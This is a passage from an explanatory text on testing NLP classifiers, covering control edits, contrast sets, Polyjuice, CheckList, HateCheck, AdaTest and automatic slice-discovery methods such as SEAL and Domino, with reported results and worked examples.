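Published results can look quite different when compared with a control edit. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed its answer in 14.1%. The difference between the two rates is well within chance, although the first rate alone might suggest gender bias.

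The size of the control edit matters too. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 patient descriptions to different degrees and asked a small Llama model whether the patient could manage at home. The share of changed answers rose from 6% when the paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens to 14% when it altered 60%. They therefore matched each control paraphrase in size to the edit it checked.

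An earlier study reported that models react to a patient's gender and style of writing. When it was re-examined with matched controls, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and none of them concerned gender. All five involved the smaller of two models and an edit that added expressive words such as "really". Repeatedly asking the model the same question was not an adequate control. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit had a larger effect than repeated sampling, but in 12 of those 14 its effect was no larger than that of paraphrasing.

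A control this strict might hide real effects. To check, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", which changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. The method can therefore detect a strong effect, but it may still miss weaker ones. The sample is only 100 descriptions, and a paraphrase sometimes changes the meaning, which makes the control seem too disruptive.

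Counting changed answers also misses small shifts in probability. On biographies of professors and nurses, swapping the person's gender in either direction changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing a man to a woman lowered the model's log-odds for "professor" by about 0.5 on average. Analysts who can see the model's probabilities should compare those as well as the answers.

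A control can also be a small word substitution instead of a paraphrase. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026), for example, replaces "said" with "stated" and "Monday" with "Tuesday". It also changes "two" to "three", which is a fair control only if the number doesn't affect the correct label.

### Contrast sets written by experts

In the tests so far, the analyst starts from an error and a suspected cause. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed preparing edits in advance. Experts take examples from a test set and make small edits that usually change the correct answer. The edited versions of one example form a contrast set. For instance, changing "once" to "before" in "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" reverses the order of events.

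The experts should not look at a model's predictions while editing, so that the set does not target one model's quirks. They also write the new reference label, which meets the third condition. Each edit took one to three minutes for most datasets, but about 15 minutes for grammatical analysis.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested strong models of the time on them. Consistency is the percentage of sets in which the model gets the original and every edited version right. The table gives three results, scored by F1 for the second task and by percentage correct for the others.

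| Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Questions that require counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Attaching a phrase to the right word | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

People scored 94.3% on the original reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so the edits did not simply make them harder. On some other datasets, people scored up to 6.8 points lower on the edited versions.

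The last row of the table shows how consistency can help with diagnosis. The "with" phrase belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders" but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". If both scores cover the same 150 sentences, the model got exactly one version right in about 76% of the pairs (64.7 + 46.0 − 2 × 17.3). A model that ignored the end of the phrase and always attached "with" to the same word would produce this pattern. Gardner and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and doubt that an ordinary test set would have revealed the problem.

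They also recommend recording what each edit changes, so that analysts can compare error rates across types of edit without inventing categories afterwards. On the questions that require counting or arithmetic, the model's F1 was 67.5 when the edit added a reasoning step but 47.3 when it changed the order of events. A good score is less informative than a bad one, because the model may still fail on edits the experts did not think of.

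### Edits generated by Polyjuice

*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021), a later paper from the same team as Errudite, uses a language model to write the edits. The model is GPT-2, fine-tuned on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences. Users can choose one of eight kinds of change, such as negation, deletion or a different quantity, and can use a blank to mark where the change should go. From "It is great for kids", Polyjuice can produce "It is not great for kids" or "It is great for no one".

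Crowdworkers judged that 76% to 86% of Polyjuice's outputs, depending on the dataset, were probably written by a native speaker. Polyjuice does not label the sentences it edits, so people still have to. Labeling took about 36 seconds per edit for pairs of sentences in which the first may imply the second, compared with about two minutes to write an edit from scratch. A sentiment classifier's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.9% on contrast sets made this way, similar to the drop on the experts' film reviews.

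Wu and colleagues also used Polyjuice to test how a RoBERTa model handles negation. They took 895 sentence pairs that the model had correctly called neutral, meaning that the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second, and negated the second sentence. Adding "not" or "n't" changed the prediction to "contradiction" about 43% of the time, while replacing a word such as "the" or "a" with "no" did so 92.8% of the time. This suggests that the model crudely associates "no" with contradiction, though some of the new predictions may be right. For example, "A woman is holding a baby by a window" does contradict "No woman is holding a baby". Someone would have to label the edited pairs to find out how many of the changed predictions are errors.

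Generated edits can help analysts look beyond the obvious words. In one study, 13 graduate students saw which words a standard method rated as important, then made their own edits to learn how the model behaved. They made 84% of these edits to the highest-rated words. They then predicted the model's answers to edits generated by Polyjuice and chosen to be surprising, and were wrong 45% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

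*Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) found that some Polyjuice outputs still contained the words "BLANK" or "EMPTY" and removed them before people rated the sentences.

### Edits by newer language models

An analyst can now ask a general-purpose language model for an edit, but the result still needs checking. Researchers usually check whether the edit is valid, meaning it has the intended effect, and minimal, meaning it changes no more than necessary. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) used a model to insert flaws into the reasoning of research papers. Annotators judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the reasoning, but only 79.4% were minimal.

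Results for shorter texts vary widely. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had five Qwen and Llama models edit texts so that the correct label would change, and asked 90 people to label the results. Depending on the model and method, the label changed in 62–87% of news stories and 42–73% of film-review sentences. It changed in all the sentence pairs tested for implication. An analyst who assumed that each edited review had the intended label could be wrong about more than half of them.

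When other language models were used to check the labels, even the best one's estimate of the success rate differed from the human estimate by 22.78 points on average. The human labels were also uncertain, with a kappa of 0.55.

Models also have trouble making edits that change their own predictions. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to make predictions such as whether someone of a given age and education earns more than $50,000. They then asked each model to change those details so that it would predict the opposite. They had already collected the model's predictions for every possible combination of details, so they knew the smallest change that would work.

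On the income task, 97% of the edits changed the prediction, but the models often changed far more than they needed to. In a similar task about house prices, OpenAI's o3 often raised every feature of the house to its maximum. When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest possible change, only 36% of the income edits changed the prediction. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, though more capable models in the study had no clear advantage. An analyst should run the edited text through the model in a fresh conversation rather than rely on the model's account of what it would have answered.

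Minimality is also hard to measure. Researchers usually count the words or characters that differ, but deleting "not" changes one word and reverses the meaning, while removing sarcasm may require a new sentence. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) adds a second measure, the share of a model's changes that fall on words people have marked as evidence for the label. This would catch an edit that changes few words but misses the marked ones.

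When side effects are unavoidable, it may be possible to cancel them out. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied reward models, which give text a numerical score, and used GPT-4o to rewrite the texts. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors too, although it was told to change only the feature being tested. In one test, the researchers added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote one of these reviews to begin with a consonant, the review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. The score rose because the typing errors were gone, but the comparison makes it look as if starting with a vowel lowers the score.

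The researchers solve this by rewriting the text twice. GPT-4o changed the new version back to begin with a vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewritten versions are free of typing errors, so comparing them removes that side effect. Over the whole set of reviews, the estimate from double rewriting stayed close to zero, as it should, while the estimate from a single rewrite became less accurate as the researchers added typing errors.

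The method assumes that GPT-4o makes the same kinds of unwanted changes in both directions, and that these changes do not alter the effect of the feature under test. This is plausible for typing errors but less certain for sarcasm, because a model might shorten a complaint when it removes the sarcasm and lengthen it when it puts the sarcasm back.

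## Scripted test suites

A counterfactual edit tests a suspected cause in one model. When the customer-message company retrains its classifier, the analyst has to repeat the test, which is easier if the edits are written as code. A test suite is a stored set of inputs and expected behaviours that a developer can run on any model for the task.

An analyst turns a diagnosis into a test by writing down which inputs to use and what the model should do with them. To test the suspicion about "thanks", a script could add the word to 200 complaints and count a failure whenever the prediction changes from "negative" to another class. The script only sends texts to the classifier and reads its predictions, so it also works on another company's classifier.

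### Capabilities and test types in CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed this approach from software engineering and called their version CheckList. It consists of a program and a table for users to fill in. The rows of the table are capabilities, meaning language skills that most tasks require. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten, among them negation, synonyms, resistance to typing errors, the order of events, and coreference (working out whom "he" or "she" refers to). The columns are three types of test:

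1. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple labelled examples of one behaviour.
2. An invariance test edits inputs in a way that should leave the prediction unchanged.
3. A directional expectation test edits inputs in a way that should move the prediction in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

A test's failure rate is the share of its cases in which the model does not behave as expected. The table shows part of the matrix for Google's sentiment service in 2019.

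| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0%: "I like this seat" should be positive | 16.2%: replacing one neutral word with another should change nothing | 34.6%: adding "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive |
| Named entities | 0.0% | 20.8%: replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" should change nothing | None |
| Negation | 76.4%: "I didn't love the food" should be negative | None | None |

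Invariance and directional tests compare two predictions by the same model, so they need no reference labels. Ribeiro and colleagues ran them on unlabelled tweets to airlines. To ignore small fluctuations, they counted an invariance failure only if the predicted class changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

A model can pass an invariance test and still be wrong. A classifier that labelled every tweet "positive" would pass every invariance test because its answer would never change. It would fail a minimum functionality test that included a few negative sentences.

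### From a template to a failure rate

Few people would write hundreds of test sentences by hand, so CheckList generates them from templates. A template is a sentence with gaps, such as this one for negation:

`I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}.`

The user supplies a list of words for each gap, and the program produces every combination. Suppose the company's analyst lists three negations, four verbs (like, love, enjoy, appreciate) and five things (delivery, packaging, product, service, website). That gives 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 sentences, from "I didn't like the delivery" to "I can't say I appreciate the website". All of them should be negative, so the analyst chooses the label only once. The results below are invented.

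| Negation | Sentences | Not labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| "didn't" | 20 | 4 |
| "don't" | 20 | 5 |
| "can't say I" | 20 | 18 |
| All | 60 | 27 |

The model fails 27 of the 60 examples, or 45%. Two thirds of the failures come from "can't say I", so the analyst can replace the vague diagnosis "weak on negation" with a narrower one. As with a query, anyone who uses the same template and lists gets the same examples.

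CheckList can suggest words for the gaps with a masked language model, which is trained to predict hidden words from their context. For "I really {mask} the flight", RoBERTa suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the user sorts these into positive, negative and neutral lists. If the user mistakenly put "regret" among the positive verbs, the suite would list negative as the correct answer for "I didn't regret the flight".

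### Failures in 2019

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019 and got similar results when they repeated the tests the following April. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa models trained on film reviews, which scored 92.7% and 94.8% on the usual benchmark. The table gives some of the failure rates in percent.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
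|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great" | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| Replacing one person's name with another | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |

BERT was 91.5% accurate on the benchmark reviews that contain a negation, yet it failed most cases in two negation tests. One likely reason is that film reviews containing "not" usually include other clues to the writer's opinion, which the test sentences lack.

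A high failure rate can have causes other than a lack of the capability in that row. BERT failed 98.4% of cases like "This aircraft is not private", which should be neutral, mostly because it had no neutral class. Its training reviews were all positive or negative, and Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral only if the probability of "positive" lay between one third and two thirds. Expected labels can also be wrong. The published table gives "negative" as the right answer for "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes." This may be a misprint, but such a label in the suite itself would make every correct answer count as a failure.

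In a second task, models had to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. BERT scored 91.1% on the benchmark and RoBERTa 91.3%. One test paired questions such as "What was Danielle Bennett's life before becoming an agent?" with the same question using "after" instead of "before". BERT wrongly labeled every pair as duplicates, while RoBERTa made no mistakes.

For question answering, Ribeiro and colleagues tested a larger BERT with an F1 of 93.2 on *SQuAD*. Given a passage in which Aaron is an editor and Mark is an actor, it answered "Mark" when asked who is not an actor, and it failed every case of this kind. They also used templates to compare how the model treated men and women. When the passage said that a man was not a doctor but a woman was, the model named the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time. With the man and woman swapped, it wrongly named the woman only 3.2% of the time.

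### Two user studies

Ribeiro and colleagues first tried CheckList with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service, which already had its own benchmarks for negation and emojis. In about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests and implemented about 20 with the researchers' help. They found many previously unknown bugs and added capabilities to test, such as handling texts of different lengths. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell from this session whether five hours of testing by another method would have found as many bugs.

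The second study had a control group. Eighteen people with NLP experience, split into three equal groups, spent two hours testing how well BERT detects duplicate questions. The control group had no help, the second group had short descriptions of the capabilities, and the third had the descriptions and the template tools. Participants rated the severity of each bug from 1 to 5, and the last row counts those rated 3 or higher.

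| Average per person | No help | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came from the list of capabilities, which is easy to copy. Templates multiplied the number of test cases but added only 0.7 bugs per person, and with six people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. Participants rated the severity of the bugs themselves, but a person who had written no tests gave nearly identical ratings overall.

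### HateCheck, a suite for one task

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied the method to a single task, deciding whether a message is hateful. They collected 59 candidate tests from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. They kept 29 and left out topics such as humour, because people disagree about whether a joke is hateful.

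Eighteen tests contain hateful messages. The other eleven contain harmless messages that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants" in contrast to "I hate immigrants". Five trained annotators labelled each of the 3,901 cases, and their agreement was 0.93 on a version of kappa for several raters. Röttger and colleagues removed 22 cases on which fewer than four annotators had agreed with the intended label, along with all other cases from the same templates, which left 3,728.

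They ran the suite on two commercial systems, Perspective and SiftNinja, and on two BERT models trained on different collections of tweets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Cases | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
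| Neutral mention ("We are a group of Muslims") | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |

SiftNinja labelled almost everything harmless, including 91% of the hateful messages, so it scored 96.2% on negated hate without having to recognise negation. Perspective made the opposite error and labelled nearly all negated hate as hateful.

The two BERT models had almost the same macro F1 on test data from their own collections, 70.8 and 70.3, yet their accuracy on neutral mentions differed by 38 points. On sentences that differ only in the group they name, the first model was 34.9% accurate for women and between 69% and 74% for the other six groups. Both models have the same architecture, so Röttger and colleagues point to the training data as an important cause.

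As with contrast sets, passing a suite proves less than failing it. Translation alone is also not enough to adapt a suite to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out the tests for reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

### Results on newer models

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Functionality learning through specification instructions*, ran the CheckList suites and HateCheck on an early version of ChatGPT. For sentiment, they report a harmonic mean of 93.1 between the benchmark score and the average pass rate on the suite. Even if the benchmark score was perfect, the average pass rate must have been at least 87%, though ChatGPT may still have failed a few tests completely.

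Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, made CheckList-style edits to 50 chat messages and 50 yes-or-no questions. When they added a negation to the questions, GPT-4o behaved as expected on 66% and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 60%. Some of the failures they report may be due to the edits. One edit changes "common" to "not uncommon", which hardly alters the question, although under their negation rule the answer should generally reverse. Another changes a question about every Chief Justice of the United States to one about every "female Chief Justice". GPT-4o changed its answer, which the researchers took as a sign of possible bias, but no woman had held the office.

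Negation remained difficult in 2026. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested open and commercial models on prompts they had previously answered correctly, now with a negation added. The answer changed in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases, depending on the model. The prompts differ from CheckList's, so these figures do not show how the same models would do on its 2019 sentences.

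### Robustness Gym

CheckList works with templates and edits, but an analyst may also want slices of real data like those Errudite selects. Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021) observed that most tools supported only some kinds of evaluation, so users had to combine several. Their toolkit, *Robustness Gym*, supports four ways to build evaluation data.

| Method | Example for film reviews |
|---|---|
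| Subpopulation | Select the reviews with fewer than 50 words |
| Transformation | Replace words with synonyms |
| Attack | Add a nonsense word such as "aaaabbbb" because it makes the model fail |
| Evaluation set | Write new reviews in the style of a newspaper columnist |

The toolkit first runs slow operations, such as tagging parts of speech, once for each example and caches the results. A piece of code called a slice builder then uses the text and the cached annotations to select or create examples. For instance, `HasPhrase(['her', 'she'])` selects texts that contain either word. Users can combine builders, for example to edit only the long reviews.

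The user then collects the slices in a test bench, which has a version number and records the source of each slice and the builders that produced it. With this record, a colleague can rebuild the slices or run them on another model. The toolkit can also turn the results into a shareable report. Goel and colleagues wanted to make reporting easier because, in September 2020, only 6.0% of the 3,301 models on the Hugging Face site had any evaluation results in their documentation.

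They tried the toolkit in a three-hour video call with a member of the team that built Salesforce's sentiment system. The team was mainly worried about bias, so they began with messages containing any of nine identity-related words and found no drop in performance. They then tried messages with words for particular topics, and performance fell by up to 18%. It fell by 6% with simulated typing errors and paraphrases, and by 5% on an outside dataset.

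They examined 172 slices in total. Performance was significantly worse on 12, though with so many comparisons some of those differences may be due to chance. The participant rated the toolkit 5 out of 5 for ease of use, but one of the researchers operated it throughout the call, so the rating is weak evidence of how easily a new user could work alone.

Other toolkits offer some of the same functions. TextAttack specialises in attacks, which search for small changes to a text that make a model fail. TextFlint combines transformations, subpopulations and attacks for a range of NLP tasks. NL-Augmenter is a shared collection of transformations and filters from many contributors. All of them need maintenance to keep working as other software changes.

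### Finding tests that the authors missed

A suite tests only for problems its writers thought of. In CheckList's tests, Microsoft's sentiment service failed on at most 4% of the clearly positive sentences and none of the negated positive ones. Two years later, people using a different tool found many failures of both kinds in the same service. For example, the service labelled "I really liked this place" positive but "I really like this place" neutral.

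That tool was AdaTest, in which a language model proposes tests and a person selects the valid ones. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, describe a loop of four steps:

1. The user starts with a few tests on one topic, which the model under test may well pass.
2. AdaTest puts about seven of them into a prompt, and GPT-3 writes between 25 and 150 similar ones.
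3. AdaTest runs these on the model under test and ranks them by how badly it fails.
4. The user reads the top few, keeps the valid ones and sorts them into topics. These go into the next prompt.

Each round brings the suggestions closer to the model's weak points. One user began with "This is not good", which Microsoft's service rated as having no chance of being positive. After accepting three suggestions, the user reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the service rated as positive with 94% confidence.

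In the first user study, ten people with a background in machine learning tested the sentiment service and GPT-2, an older text generator. They had eight minutes for each combination of model, topic and tool. With AdaTest they found about five times as many failures per minute as with CheckList.

In the second, 24 people without technical training looked for harmless political statements that Perspective would call toxic. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as when they wrote statements unaided. They always used AdaTest second, after five minutes of practice, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for at most a factor of 2.5. Participants also wrote statements on behalf of their political opponents. People from that side were only half as likely to accept these as something they might post, so it matters who selects the tests.

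These figures measure how quickly people find failures, not how often the model fails in general. They also can't be used to compare models, because AdaTest steers each search towards the weaknesses of the model under test. For example, a set of immigration tests that came from the search on Microsoft's service at first found no failures in Google's, but one more round of suggestions exposed some.

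A later version, AdaTest++, gives users more help with organising what they find and testing hypotheses about it, according to *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024).

### What a failure rate depends on

The 45% in the earlier example depends on which negations the analyst happened to list. Without "can't say I", the classifier would have failed 9 of 40 sentences, or 22.5%. With two more phrases that it misread as often as that one, it would have failed 63 of 100. A list of 500 things would produce 6,000 sentences and a failure rate that looks very precise, but it would still test only three negations. To estimate how often the classifier misreads negated messages from customers, the analyst needs a random sample of real ones instead.

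Published results vary just as much. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) found that the same small model's failure rate ranged from 24.57% to 100% depending on the template. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found very different accuracy for negation written as a prefix ("unlikely") and as a separate word ("not likely"). *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) showed that slight rewording can change the size of the measured social bias and even its direction.

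Analysts can check for this by rewording their own templates. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of how models rate the people of different places, tried four alternative wordings on two commercial models. Neither model looked less biased on the original wording, so there was no sign that a developer had tuned a model to it. But GPT-6 Luna refused to rate intelligence in 10% of cases with the original wording and in 61% when the scale was reversed.

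Template sentences can also be unlike anything people write. In HateCheck, however, annotators marked only 23 of the 3,901 cases as unrealistic, and no two annotators marked the same case. Instead of relying on templates, *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) uses GPT-3.5 to write messages in varied styles and a second model to filter out those that do not fit the test.

Another remedy is to edit real messages, as invariance and directional tests do, but some of the edits will be faulty. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) ran about 550,000 tests of this kind on three language models, using 36 types of edit. The average failure rate was 18%, and GPT-4 had the lowest at 14%. The same researchers read 937 of the apparent failures and judged about 62% of them to be real, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026). If those 937 are typical, the true failure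 rate is nearer 11%. *LLMORPH* (2026) reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the edit and the task. Analysts should therefore read a sample of failures from each test before they trust its failure rate.

### Training on the tests

When a model fails a test, its developer may add the test cases to the training data. The model will then probably pass, but it may have learned only the template's pattern. Ribeiro and Lundberg tried this on a RoBERTa model that detects duplicate questions. In one CheckList test, "How do I become more patient?" and "How do I become less irritable?" count as duplicates. After training on such pairs, the model also labeled pairs with "more British" and "less American" as duplicates.

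When Ribeiro and Lundberg trained the model on six CheckList tests, its accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 91.9% to 91.0%. But on PAWS, a more difficult set of sentence pairs from another source, it fell from 44.4% to 32.9%. Training on AdaTest cases raised it to 53.8%. To create those cases, they searched again after each round of training, found the new shortcuts and added cases against them.

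A suite is no longer a fair test of a model that has trained on it. Holding out random cases is not enough, because sentences from one template are nearly identical. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023) therefore holds out whole tests, so a model might train on typing errors and be evaluated on negation. *Checking HateCheck* (2022) does the same with HateCheck and also holds out all the cases about particular groups of people. Neither method helps if the developer of a commercial model has trained it on a published suite without saying so. The analyst can then write new templates for the same capabilities and compare the failure rates on the published and new cases.

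Developers can also put a suite's rules into the prompt, for example that typing errors in a question do not affect its answer. Luz de Araujo and Roth did this for seven models. When the prompt also contained examples, the rules raised ChatGPT's combined score on duplicate questions from 77.3 to 80.1 but lowered its score on sentiment from 91.3 to 89.4. Across the models, the rules helped most with conventions, such as ignoring an irrelevant introduction to a question. Scores fell most on tests of negation, antonyms and coreference.

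## Automatic search for weak slices, and telling real ones from chance

Queries, edits and test suites all start from something a person suspects. In slice discovery, an algorithm searches for slices with high error rates that nobody specified in advance. The customer-message company could give such an algorithm its classifier and 10,000 labelled messages, and get back a short list of slices such as "messages about gift cards". Some may be real weaknesses that nobody had thought of, but others may have high error rates in this sample only by chance.

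### What the algorithms look for

The input is a trained model and a set of labelled examples. These should not come from the training data, on which a model may make almost no mistakes. The output is one or more subsets that meet two conditions:

1. The model's error rate on the subset exceeds the average by at least a chosen margin, usually written ε.
2. A person can describe what the examples have in common.

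Without the second condition the task would be trivial, since the set of all misclassified messages has an error rate of 100%.

Researchers differ over which average to use. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, compare the slice with the whole dataset, while Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, compare it with the examples outside the slice. If the slice makes up a share s of the data, the two gaps are related by

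gap to the whole = (1 − s) × gap to the rest

In the earlier example, the classifier misread 75% of the 40 complaints containing "thanks", 50% of the other 60 and 60% of all 100. The slice's error rate is therefore 25 points higher than the rate for the other complaints, but only 15 points (0.6 × 25) higher than the overall rate. A margin of 20 points would include this slice only if it is compared with the other complaints.

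*AutoSlicer* (2022) uses a significance test instead of a fixed margin and reports any slice whose p-value falls below the user's threshold. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the slice were no different. With enough data, a gap of half a point can pass such a test.

### Clustering the worst mistakes and naming the clusters

One approach is to group the errors and then ask a language model what each group has in common. Rajani, Liang and colleagues (2022) did this in *SEAL*, a tool for text classifiers. It works in five steps:

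1. Calculate the loss for each example, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. Keep the examples with the highest loss, for instance the top 2%. These are the model's most confident mistakes.
2. Take each example's embedding, a list of numbers from the model's last hidden layer. Texts that the model processes in similar ways have similar embeddings.
3. Group the embeddings with k-means++, which assigns each text to the nearest of several centres and moves the centres until the groups settle. For n texts, SEAL uses about √(n/2) groups.
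4. Split large groups until each has fewer than 25 texts.
5. Put the texts of each group into a prompt and ask GPT-3 for a short, precise label.

Given 10,000 customer messages, SEAL would keep 200 and sort them into about ten groups. It includes the fourth step because GPT-3 gave larger groups uninformative labels such as "customer reviews of products".

The groups consist almost entirely of errors, so accuracy within them is uninformative. Rajani and colleagues instead measured accuracy on every evaluation example that matched a label. The table shows four of their results.

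| Data | Label | Examples | Accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Club reviews | 574 | 90% | 95% |
| Yelp | Waterfront business reviews | 11 | 72% | 95% |
| Amazon | Bath product reviews | 78 | 79% | 89% |
| Amazon | SD card reviews | 13 | 61% | 89% |

The result for clubs is hard to attribute to chance. The result for waterfront businesses rests on three errors in 11 reviews. A random group of 11 would contain three or more errors about 1.5% of the time, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because SEAL began with the errors and looked for something they shared. The researchers then counted the same errors again when they measured the accuracy.

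SEAL also revealed wrong reference labels. Some groups had names like "trashy movies" although their reviews were labeled positive, and in many of these cases the model had been right.

### Rules made of words

Another approach searches only among slices that already have a readable description. In *iSEA* (Yuan, Vig and Rajani, 2022), each slice is defined by a rule such as "the text contains 'delicious'". The tool records whether the model classified each text correctly, then trains a random forest (a set of small decision trees) to predict the errors from words and short phrases. It keeps the words that were useful for this prediction, usually fewer than 500, and calculates the error rate for each word and for combinations of words. It reports a rule if the error rate is above average and the rule covers at least 5% of the data.

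Yuan and colleagues avoid rules about missing words, because a rule about texts that don't contain "blue", for example, is hard to act on. They also limit each rule to two conditions and give it a p-value and a bootstrap interval. However, 500 words give 124,750 possible pairs, and a p-value calculated for one rule isn't adjusted for the others the program tried.

A word rule can also miss a weakness. Satisfied customers write "thanks" too, and the classifier labels most of their messages correctly. Messages containing "thanks" might therefore have a below-average error rate, even though the classifier mislabels three quarters of the complaints among them.

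Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022), in *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, added more general terms from WordNet, a dictionary database, to the features, so that a rule could refer to "edible fruit" and cover both apples and lemons. They learned the rules on 90% of the development data and discarded any rule that was less than 60% accurate at predicting errors on the other 10%.

For a model that answers questions about pictures, this produced 404 rules covering 14.1% of the errors. Many concerned text in the picture. For example, the model was wrong on 82.7% of questions that began with "what" and asked about a letter. Sending such questions to a model that can read text raised overall accuracy from 69.64% to 69.82%. Some rules about "where" questions exposed a problem with the scoring, which had marked "table" wrong when the reference answer was "on desk".

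For RoBERTa on a set of common-sense questions, 81 rules covered 60.8% of the errors. One rule selected questions whose answer contained "kitchen", where the error rate was 100%. It covered 1.41% of the errors, which is consistent with 4 errors out of 283. A tenth of the data would contain, on average, fewer than one of those four, so the held-out check provides very little evidence about a rule this narrow.

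### Mixture models that use the errors

Domino clusters all the examples, right and wrong, and uses the model's mistakes to decide which belong together. It assumes that each example comes from one of several hidden groups, and that each group has a typical embedding, a typical mix of reference labels and a typical mix of predictions. The algorithm estimates how likely each example is to belong to each group, updates the groups to fit, and repeats this until little changes. It tries to maximise

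Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

where Sⱼ is group j, and zᵢ, yᵢ and ŷᵢ are the embedding, reference label and prediction of example i. The user sets γ. At zero, only the similarity of the embeddings counts. Higher values favour groups in which the model makes the same kind of mistake.

Suppose two groups contain the same kind of sarcastic complaint, and the classifier predicts "positive" for 90% of the complaints in group A and 10% of those in group B. If a complaint misread as positive is equally close to both groups, the odds that it belongs to A are 9 to 1 when γ is 1. When γ is 10, Domino's default, they are 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. The algorithm therefore sorts the misread complaints into A and the others into B. Group A then has a very high error rate, but the description "sarcastic complaints" also fits group B.

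Domino keeps the groups in which labels and predictions differ most. It names each group with the closest phrase from a list of thousands, using an embedding that covers both pictures and text.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases with a known weak slice, created by making one kind of example rare, linking it to a misleading feature or corrupting its labels. Domino found the slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For natural images, its top-ranked description was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of weakness. All the data were images or recordings of brain activity, so the results do not show how well Domino works on text.

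### Results on text

*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark for text that covers nine classification datasets, including film reviews, pairs of questions and toxic comments. The paper also proposes a mixture model, Edisa, which replaces Domino's reference label with the distance between that label and the classifier's predicted probabilities.

In the main test, each method learned its weak slices from labelled data and then flagged unlabelled examples that the model would probably get wrong. The table gives the percentage of flagged examples that the model did get wrong, averaged over the nine datasets.

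| Model tested | Edisa | Domino | Least confident predictions | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.3 | 50.7 | 51.3 | 31.2 |
| RoBERTa | 57.0 | 46.7 | 50.2 | 31.6 |
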